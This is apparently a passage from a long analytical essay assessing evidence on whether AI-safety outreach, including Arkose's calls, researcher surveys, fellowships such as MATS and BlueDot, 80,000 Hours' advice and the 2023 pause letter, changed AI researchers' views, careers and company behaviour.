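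The interviews give fairly good evidence that a long private conversation can change how researchers think about AI risk. They give weaker evidence that about one in eight did something about it, and almost none about what they did.

### Arkose's calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered similar conversations to experienced machine-learning professionals such as professors and research engineers. Arkose usually had a single call with each person, lasting 37 minutes on average, whereas most training fellowships last weeks or months. The caller explained catastrophic risks from AI, related safety research to the person's own expertise, and suggested jobs, funding or experts to talk to. Arkose held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed because it ran out of money.

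Arkose's main evidence was a feedback form it sent after each call. In a funding appeal shortly before Arkose closed, it reported that 52% of professionals completed the form and that 79% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

Non-response leaves a wide range here too. Out of every 100 people called, 52 returned the form and about 41 of them reported an acceleration. Even if every answer is accurate, the true share could be anywhere from 41%, if the call helped none of the other 48, to 89%, if it helped all of them. People who found the call a waste of time were probably less likely to return the form, so the true share is more likely to be below the 79% found among those who did than above it.

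By their own account, most of the people the calls helped would have done the same things a few months later. In an earlier Arkose update on the first 86 responses, about 53 people reported an acceleration of up to three months, 12 reported three to twelve months, and three reported a significant change of trajectory. When Arkose had 115 responses, the number reporting a change of trajectory was still three.

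The calls could still be worth paying for. Arkose put its costs at about $1,000 per call, which comes to between $1,100 and $2,400 for each person accelerated, depending on how the 48% who did not respond would have answered. That is cheap if a professor begins useful safety research two months sooner. But "involvement in AI safety" can mean anything from reading papers to leading a research group, and people who filled in the form minutes after a friendly call were predicting their own behavior.

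Arkose also sent a form six months after the call, which came closer to measuring what participants did. After 223 calls, it had 12 responses. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Some of the 223 had not yet reached six months, so 12 out of 223 understates the response rate. The job applications also can't be generalized to all participants, because people with something to report had more reason to reply. When a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes, it said that privacy made specific successes hard to share.

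The people who took Arkose's calls were also heavily self-selected. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 professionals a week, and 2.3% responded. People who accept such an invitation may already be interested in the subject, so Arkose's results are weak evidence of what would happen if it called everyone on its list. A public event can attract an even less typical crowd. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares polled started with an average estimate about three times that of AI researchers, who had answered a similar question in 2023 with an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

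Gates made the early calls, and Victoria Brook, who took over as director in 2024, made the later ones. Of the people who gave feedback, 79% reported an acceleration after a call with Gates and 76% after a call with Brook. The similar rates may mean that the method doesn't require an especially gifted persuader, or that about three quarters of professionals will give kind feedback to anyone who has just spent half an hour discussing their career.

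Arkose started with $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk. In 2025 it sought another $200,000, which, with its remaining money, would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. Several funders said it nearly met their standard for funding, but none gave enough. Arkose got little explanation and could only guess that funders feared a bad call might permanently put a senior researcher off AI safety. Its closure does not show that the calls failed, but donors who wanted more people in AI safety preferred to spend their money elsewhere, even though Arkose had offered to share more of its impact analysis privately.

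### Which readings researchers preferred

Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, also tested which introductions to AI risk appealed to researchers in the field. They sent essays and talks to randomly selected authors from major conferences and paid them to take part. Twenty-eight scored each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

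The raters preferred a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley. A talk by Gates and an essay by Samuel Bowman, who studies language models, came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, both then at Open Philanthropy, came last, although people in effective altruism admired them. The raters wanted to hear from AI researchers and asked for empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical argument and an emphasis on fear.

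This is useful advice about tone, but the test did not measure persuasion. Readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's series spends little time on AI risk, so it may have scored well because it said less that a skeptic would reject. The authors' reputations may also have mattered, since nobody tested the same essay under different authors' names. One of the best-rated items was by Gates, whose name appeared throughout the survey.

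Field's randomized reading experiment could have detected persuasion. Readers found an excerpt by Russell the most plausible of the four texts, but it changed their beliefs no more clearly than the others did, so researchers can evidently find a warning reasonable without changing their beliefs. Some readers complained that a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner merely extended lines on a graph.

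Field thinks unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas is part of the problem. In his survey, 63% of experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. Another term, "scalable oversight", was equally unfamiliar to 58%. It refers to the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

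Field's correlations do not establish that ignorance causes skepticism, or that teaching researchers the concepts would make them more careful, because people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. About 9% of his sample were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship he had attended, and they would naturally both know the terms and take the risks seriously. The link was also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at -0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view. Field's own experiment was small, but its lack of a clear effect is better evidence on this question than his correlations.

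### What a comparison group adds

The ACM experiment by McNamara and colleagues shows how easily a study without a comparison group can mislead. They told every participant to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. Half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the other half read that it was based on the ACM code of ethics and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

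One dilemma was based on a lawsuit between the self-driving car company Waymo and Uber over files that an engineer had taken home. Participants could download company data to a personal drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 41 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 47 of the 56 in the comparison group, or 84% of each group.

The comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal. A difference might have appeared if that group had read nothing about ethics. The researchers also checked whether students had ignored the code. They tracked who opened the page or stayed on it for at least 30 seconds, dropped the two who had done neither, and still found no difference.

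With groups of about 50, the study could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points. Earlier experiments in other professions had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when shown a code of ethics. Emerson Murphy-Hill, a co-author, told NC State (2018) that the question now was what the profession could do to promote ethical behavior.

Gates could have made a similar comparison by interviewing a second group of researchers about another topic, such as the future of computer chips, and emailing both groups six months later. If 10% of the second group had also credited the interview with a new action at work, politeness or coincidence would explain most of the 15% in the first group. If nobody had, Gates's result would be much more impressive. Arkose could have randomly chosen which applicants to call immediately and which to call six months later,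 then compared their job applications and publications in the meantime.

### Surveys as a measure of opinion

The main evidence on whether opinion in the field has shifted comes from large surveys. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, ran surveys of published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues reported a similar survey from autumn 2019. All four surveys asked whether AI safety research should have a higher priority than it had at the time.

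| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted safety research prioritized more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

Support for safety research rose by about 20 percentage points after 2016. Zhang and colleagues warned that they had changed the definition of safety research, which they now described broadly as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. But AI Impacts kept its questions almost the same between rounds and found nearly the same level of support in 2022 as Zhang and colleagues had, so the new definition probably does not explain the whole increase.

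Safety campaigns may have contributed to the increase between 2016 and 2022, since they were active throughout those years and campaigners wanted this change. But AI also became far more capable, and scandals over biased algorithms and self-driving car crashes gave researchers other reasons to want safer systems. The field was also growing quickly, and many people who answered in 2022 had not been publishing in 2016, so the average could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

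Survey results after 2019 give less support to the idea that campaigns changed researchers' views. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported on the 2023 round, conducted in October, after the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters about AI risk. Support for more safety research was one percentage point higher than the year before. The 2023 round invited researchers from six publication venues, up from two, which could have hidden a small change. But if that year's publicity had changed many researchers' minds about safety research, the results should have shown it.

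Their estimate of the danger barely moved either. In all three AI Impacts rounds, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. But after ChatGPT, researchers on the whole expected powerful AI sooner. *Thousands of AI Authors* reported an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier.

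Researchers can also want more safety research while thinking that others should do it. In Gates's interviews, only 13 of the 55 researchers who answered were open to doing alignment research themselves, and many of the rest assumed that companies or governments were already handling the problem. Field's results suggest that agreement can also be shallow. In his survey, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% said AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have had other catastrophes in mind, or they may have agreed with the first statement because it sounded responsible.

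### The dispute over framing and funding

The 5% figure made headlines in January 2024, and some AI researchers objected. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he had read the questions and declined to take part. He said many were written from the perspective of people who already believed AI might end humanity, and some asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how extinction would happen. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism.

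Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The invitation had described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so skeptics did not quit in large numbers when extinction came up. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. She wrote that funding for such surveys was easy to find and that much of it went on paying people $50 each to respond, which would make little sense for anyone who wanted a biased sample.

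This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried activists produced the result, but a weaker one to Dietterich, who objected to the questions themselves. People who had barely considered the matter gave the same number as everyone else, which is a little troubling because 5% may be what someone types when they have no real view but don't want to say zero. A separate study found that people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replied that only one study had found this, and that anyone who meant a tiny number could have entered zero.

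She agrees that framing matters, and tests for it by asking similar questions in different ways. The effects can be enormous: respondents in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave full automation of every occupation an even chance only by 2116, although the first would seem to imply the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk of over-representing researchers who are optimistic about the field. The trend in the table is more reliable than any single percentage, because a question that inflates the answer in one year should also inflate it in the next.

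Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, guessed that busy senior people were missing from the results. She had ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities. For anyone interested in what AI companies do, this may be a more serious flaw than the funding, because the surveys are most likely to miss the researchers whose decisions matter most.

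Zhang and colleagues' survey is not a fully independent check on AI Impacts either, since it also received support from an Open Philanthropy grant.

### Whether a survey has changed what anyone did

Publishing survey results can also persuade people. Grace argues that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that her results disproved this. A researcher with private doubts might speak up after learning that many colleagues share them, and a company might find it harder to dismiss a worry shared by researchers in its own field. The paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

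The message tended to get stronger as it spread. In TIME, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers' views varied widely but that they all agreed on the need to prioritize safety research, but 30% had not said it should have a higher priority than it did. Readers of the press coverage may have thought the field was more united than it was.

Nobody appears to have shown that a published survey changed what a developer did. Testing whether one changes researchers' intentions would not be especially hard. Someone could show the results to a random half of a group of researchers and later compare how many in each half had applied for safety jobs or raised concerns at work. For companies, the best evidence would be an internal document that cited a survey as a reason for a decision, and no such document is publicly known.

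Some surveys ask researchers what they would do. Zhang and colleagues found that 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Employers who believed these answers would have a reason to avoid such work, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. But answering a questionnaire doesn't commit anyone to resigning, and Gates's follow-up showed that stated interest can be a poor predictor of action.

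Opinion may since have moved further. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' survey had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. The two surveys may not be comparable, and researchers in 2026 had seen much more powerful systems, so attributing a change to the campaigns would require better evidence. Researchers would also have to give something up if development slowed, which makes a slowdown harder for them to support than extra safety research.

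## Career programs and where their participants went to work

Changing jobs can be much harder for a researcher than agreeing with a survey question. Career programs try to make the change easier through training, advice and introductions to employers. Three of the best known are MATS, a 12-week fellowship in which established researchers supervise newcomers; BlueDot Impact, which runs short courses; and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit rooted in effective altruism that gives free career advice.

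Arkose had to email hundreds of professionals a week to arrange a few calls, whereas MATS and 80,000 Hours turn most applicants away. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. This popularity makes the programs' results look good but also hard to interpret, because people who compete for a place in AI safety might well have entered the field without help.

### What the programs report

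MATS had trained about 450 fellows before its summer 2026 round. According to the recruitment post *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. In another announcement, MATS gave the 80% figure only for people who had graduated before 2025, which leaves out recent fellows who may still be looking for work.

For *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), MATS surveyed people from its first four rounds, and 72 of them replied, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had formal alignment roles and another 29% were doing independent alignment research, for a total of 78%. Among everyone surveyed, the total could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what the people who didn't reply were doing. Public profiles, which don't depend on survey replies, suggest that MATS's figure was roughly right. Among more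 than 600 participants in nine fellowships, about a third of them from MATS, a similar share seemed to work in AI safety, though this was a quick count that relied on one person's judgment of which jobs qualified.

People who work on AI safety after a career program do not always have jobs in the field. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed a small group who had continued their research after the main program. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety, but only 6% were at technical safety organizations. A third were independent researchers, 22% were doing PhDs, and 17% had not found employment. These percentages fit a group of 18, so the 6% was probably one person.

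MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, and 123 responded. When asked how the program had helped them, they most often mentioned better research skills, a stronger résumé, professional connections and a reference from their mentor. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact, because successful alumni were more likely to take part.

BlueDot Impact has more than 10,000 alumni, and its courses take 25 to 40 hours. It advertises that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it has not published how it defines an impactful role or how many graduates the percentage is based on. Its figures for its 2022 alignment course are more informative. Of the roughly 330 people who took the course, 123 (37%) were working more or less full time on AI safety two years later.

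80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for career advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls. Callers rated the calls' usefulness at 6.03 out of 7 on average, but these ratings are weak evidence of where callers went to work. Data from its job board are better evidence. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity there in 2024, and thought the true number of placements might be up to three times higher. It later surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 more placements, according to its *Half-year update* on late 2025.

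Not all of these placements are in AI safety, since the board also lists jobs in areas such as global health and animal welfare. They also include fellowships such as MATS. If someone finds MATS through the job board and then gets a safety job, both organizations can count it as a success, so adding the programs' totals would count some people twice.

### How many went to frontier AI companies

MATS's 2025 survey recorded what kind of organization its alumni worked for, but its categories overlap too much to show how many were at frontier AI companies. The most useful estimate, from the nine fellowships, is that about 30 participants, or 4.5%, were at frontier AI companies in roles outside the safety teams. Some of the 30 may have worked in policy or operations, so the number doing capabilities work was probably lower. The estimate leaves out people on the companies' safety teams, whose work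 may also have made the models more useful.

Thirty people is a small number for companies that employ thousands, so the fellowships do not appear to have been a major source of capabilities staff. But headcount can be a poor measure of influence in this industry, where a small group who left OpenAI started Anthropic. The estimate also covers only fellowships, and far more people read 80,000 Hours' website or take a BlueDot course.

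The companies attract the people these programs train. Most of the fellows in the 2024 MATS extension wanted to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and did. Some MATS mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. BlueDot tells prospective students that hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community. Campaigners who want safety-minded people inside these companies would see these ties as a strength, but those who want to slow the companies down might not.

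### What participants would have done anyway

BlueDot has published an estimate of how its 2022 course affected graduates' careers. In 2024, 123 graduates, or 37% of the class, were working on AI safety, and 18 of them had already been doing so when the course began. BlueDot compared the others' survey answers with the career plans they had described in 2022, and concluded that about 20 of them, or about 6% of the class, would not have been in the field without the course. It believed it had helped the remaining 85 get there sooner or find better opportunities.

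Plans recorded before a course are better evidence than later memories, which can be biased in the course's favor. But they are still a weak guide to what people would have done without the course. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, some students with no plans to work on safety might have changed their minds even without taking a course, in which case even 20 is too high.

MATS asked alumni about their research as well as their jobs. About 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, a figure that combines weaker and stronger claims. Ten percent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Thirty percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People willing to do three months of unpaid safety research are among those most likely to have found another way into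 the field.

80,000 Hours has relied on similar testimony. In an older review, it counted a "significant plan change" when someone said that its work had shifted their career plans and that they expected to do more good as a result. Staff then sorted these changes by their own estimate of how much difference 80,000 Hours had made.

Rejected applicants would provide a better comparison. In 2026, each MATS mentor ranked applicants, and MATS made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. The last person to get an offer and the first to miss out were probably similar. For example, if 80% of the people just above the cutoff for offers worked in AI safety 18 months later, and 70% of those just below it did, MATS would have raised the chance of a safety career by about ten percentage points for people near the cutoff. The other 70 points would mostly reflect whom MATS selects.

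None of 17 AI safety talent programs, including MATS and BlueDot, has published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has studied MATS's impact in detail but has not released its findings. MATS has a practical reason not to assign places by lottery, since its mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they supervise. But it could use public profiles to track past applicants without changing how it admits people.

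Such a comparison would measure only what MATS adds to a field that has other programs, and would therefore understate the value of fellowships as a whole. About one in five participants in the nine fellowships had done more than one, so some people MATS turned down would have received similar training elsewhere. The comparison would also cover only borderline applicants, and some organizers believe that a few outstanding participants account for most of a program's impact. Outstanding applicants, however, are also the most likely to have succeeded without the program.

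*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* argues that a career change can add less than it appears to when many people compete for the same role. If a program's graduate is hired over an almost equally good candidate, the program has changed who does the work more than how much work gets done.

Employers know more than participants do about whether a program affected a hire, because they have seen the other candidates. 80,000 Hours has begun to ask them, and among the 45 that gave usable answers, people from its job board made up about 21% of the top candidates. Its headhunting team, which sends employers lists of promising people, had run 491 searches by mid-2025 and learned of 24 placements in which its search made some difference. 80,000 Hours disclosed in a 2026 job advertisement that about half of the people who got jobs the team tried to fill were never in its database.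 These results are modest, but they are more believable than most because they allow for many cases in which the programs made no difference.

### Growth in the number of people working on AI safety

In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 400 people were working directly on catastrophic risks from AI. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact said that about two to three thousand people were working full time on making AI go well. Both figures are rough and they cover slightly different work, but the field has clearly grown several times over.

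Career programs account for some of this growth. They trained many of the people now in the field, and interest appears to have been rising before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. Applications for 80,000 Hours' advising more than doubled that year, from 2,193 to 5,663. But 80,000 Hours was advertising heavily by then, and many applicants may have wanted to work on other problems.

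Growth in the AI safety workforce also depends on money for salaries. Governments opened AI safety institutes, philanthropists funded nonprofits, and AI companies expanded their safety teams, all while AI was improving quickly. Outreach may have helped persuade some of these funders to spend the money. The training programs cannot be credited with every job their graduates fill, especially when graduates outnumber jobs.

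There may now be far more graduates than jobs. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about as many as already work in the field, though some will be repeat participants or students not yet looking for work. The field also seems to be shorter of experienced managers, mentors and grantmakers than of junior researchers, so training another junior researcher probably adds less than it did in 2022.

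### Influence from inside, or help for the race

People who think AI safety is worth working on disagree about whether to do it at the companies they fear. The main argument for joining one is that staff can study the strongest models before release, use far more computing power than most outsiders can afford, and talk to the people who decide how to train the next system. Outsiders cannot easily study some practical problems, such as how to make a model refuse dangerous requests without becoming worse at ordinary ones. Employees may also have some influence over a company that, as Belfield argued, cannot easily replace them.

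Critics reply that most jobs at a frontier AI company help it develop AI faster, and that safety work can too, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. A respected safety team may also make a company look more responsible to recruits, customers and governments. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, but it is plausible, since OpenAI's mission seems to have helped it recruit.

Some jobs are hard to classify as either safety work or commercial work. In 2025 Joseph Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A model with sound values may be safer, but it is probably also more pleasant to use, which helps Anthropic sell it.

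80,000 Hours has become more cautious about jobs at leading AI companies. In 2023, its article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that many roles had high potential to reduce risks, and listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance among the advantages. The August 2024 revision, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, changed "many roles" to "some roles" and recommended against taking a job mainly to influence a company's culture or decisions. It still considered some safety, security and policy roles among the most valuable anywhere, but advised readers to avoid most other jobs at these companies, including capabilities research, marketing and fundraising, unless they had great confidence in the company's leaders.

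80,000 Hours said that events since the first version had made it more concerned. OpenAI's board had failed to remove Altman, and several senior safety staff had resigned, reportedly after the company withheld computing power it had publicly promised them. OpenAI had also used departing employees' equity to pressure them into promising not to criticize it. These events are evidence that people inside a company cannot easily change its course. However, outsiders learned about some of the problems from people who left, which is one advantage of having worked there.

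In its revised advice, 80,000 Hours rejects a common defense of capabilities jobs, that someone else would do the work anyway. It argues that a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and that high salaries suggest the company is short of talent. The same reasoning makes safety placements look more valuable, so a program that calls those placements decisive cannot fairly dismiss its capabilities placements as replaceable.

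80,000 Hours quoted an anonymous adviser who argued that one more capabilities researcher would add very little, since about 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, and that the experience might make that person much better at safety work later. The adviser excluded large funders and major labs from this argument. It is also weaker for a program that advises thousands of people than for one person choosing a job. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify harmful work.

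Critics of this advice also point to the safety movement's ties to the companies, as Williams (2026) does in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. 80,000 Hours discloses one such tie. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She owns equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. The 2024 revision was much harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic. The companies' records at the time could explain the difference, but readers have good reason to want the same judgment from someone without this connection.

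By 2026, 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin was asking all frontier AI staff to consider whether they could do more good in another role. In *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work*, he wrote that helping with capabilities looked worse than before, particularly if it brought forward AI that could take over AI research. He did not tell everyone to leave, and elsewhere he called for more employees to speak up from within. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* credited OpenAI employees with winning clarifications and commitments from the company about its political activities. It also named former employees who had gone on to influential work outside, such as Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

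In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter urging AI researchers who prioritize safety to leave frontier companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He acknowledged that staff had real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources. But he argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work could conflict with the company's main goal of shipping the next model. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to do their own jobs safely. Bengio also used the letter to recruit for LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded to build AI that is safe by design.

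### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Bengio had dismissed the warnings for years. In the letter, he recalls playing down colleagues' arguments because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would solve the problem in time. He says ChatGPT changed his mind by showing him that the field was much further along than he had assumed. He then decided to devote himself to reducing AI's risks.

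Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural-network research had set off the 2012 bidding war, changed course around the same time, leaving Google in May 2023, at 75. He said he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. He too had heard the arguments long before. In 2015 Bostrom asked him why he continued his research despite his fears about how governments would use it, and Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". After leaving Google, he said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but recent language models had changed his mind, including one that could explain why a joke was funny. He also now believed that digital systems had an advantage over brains, because identical copies can share what each has learned.

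A sudden improvement in the technology influenced both men more than years of argument had. This fits Gates's finding that researchers rarely worried about AGI until they believed it was possible. But the earlier warnings may have been necessary, since they gave both men a reason to see an impressive chatbot as a danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on deep learning, saw the same progress while leading AI research at Meta but remained a prominent skeptic of AI safety.

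## The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause

Bengio's change of mind became public in March 2023, when he signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. They asked a handful of companies to do one specific thing for a limited time, so checking whether the companies did it is easier than usual.

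### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated March 22, and the press began covering it a week later. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately halt, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released on March 14. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the sale of existing products could continue.

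The letter asked companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules for designing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked developers to help governments set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, establish liability for harm and fund safety research.

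A month before the letter, OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems. The drafters cited this statement and wrote "That point is now" as part of their case for a pause.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on March 31, 2023, suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run, but gave no threshold. It also conceded that the government measures the letter called for would take longer than six months.

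The reported number of signatures varies by date. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 at the launch, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two months later, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the total at over 50,000, which may have included unverified names. The Future of Life Institute displayed 33,705 in February 2026 and 31,810 that August. Some early signatures were fake because someone had shared the letter online before its release and pranksters added other people's names.

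The signatories included the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Neither company was known to be training a model that could rival GPT-4, so the pause would have required them to change little. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

### How the companies answered

In a podcast released on March 31, an interviewer asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop. He replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). Pichai liked the spirit of the letter and took it as a conversation starter, but he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. Microsoft declined to comment.

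Altman was more critical. At an MIT event on April 13, he said he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust, according to Business Insider, but that it missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). On May 16, Senator Josh Hawley asked him at a hearing whether he would stop for six months (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Altman said that what mattered was audits, safety standards and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He asked what companies were supposed to do when the six months ended, and whether they would pause for another six. He expected that OpenAI would someday find something it did not understand and need to stop, but said it had seen nothing yet that would make it too dangerous to train the next model.

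In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute said it believed the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, which a joint public commitment would relieve. Pichai's answer fits that theory, since he objected to stopping alone, but Altman's does not. Altman told the Senate that he saw no reason not to train a new model, so a promise by Google to stop would not have persuaded him unless campaigners had first convinced him that the next model might be dangerous.

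### What the companies did during the six months

No frontier AI company announced a pause, and none is known to have said publicly that the letter changed its plans for training or releasing a model.

Google provides the clearest evidence of noncompliance. On May 10, seven weeks after the letter's date, it released the language model PaLM 2 and said that a more advanced one, Gemini, was already in training. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) noted that Google's newly merged AI division, Google DeepMind, was developing Gemini. In December, Google presented Gemini and reported that the largest version outscored GPT-4 on most of the tests it had run. Google therefore spent part of the six months training the kind of model the signatories wanted it to put off.

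Other companies released models that the proposed pause would have allowed. Anthropic released Claude 2 on July 11, and Meta released Llama 2 a week later. Neither was generally as capable as GPT-4. The signatories had asked for a limit on only the most powerful models, so a company could comply without slowing its efforts to catch up with OpenAI.

Investment also continued after the letter. Amazon announced in September that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) listed this among other developments and concluded that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun". The companies were already racing before the letter, so it did not set off the race, if that is what Gizmodo meant. Microsoft had committed $10 billion to OpenAI, and Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In February, Microsoft's chief executive,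 Satya Nadella, had launched a new version of Bing with the words "a race starts today".

### Why the wait for GPT-5 is weak evidence of an effect

OpenAI's conduct looks more like compliance. Asked at MIT about training GPT-5, Altman said, "We are not and won't for some time" (The Verge, reproduced on Slashdot). A month later he told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months. The company did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

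But OpenAI had not been training GPT-5 before the letter either. A spokesperson said so on the day the news broke, according to Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. An early draft of the letter had wrongly described GPT-5 as already in training. Altman also told the Senate that OpenAI had waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it, so training ended by mid-September 2022. OpenAI had therefore apparently already gone at least six months without starting GPT-5 before the letter appeared.

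OpenAI also had practical reasons to wait. At the same MIT event, Altman said that the era of ever-larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). According to The Information, his engineers were also busy with a different model, code-named Arrakis, which they began working on in late 2022 and which was supposed to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. They dropped it by mid-2023 because it was less efficient than they had hoped.

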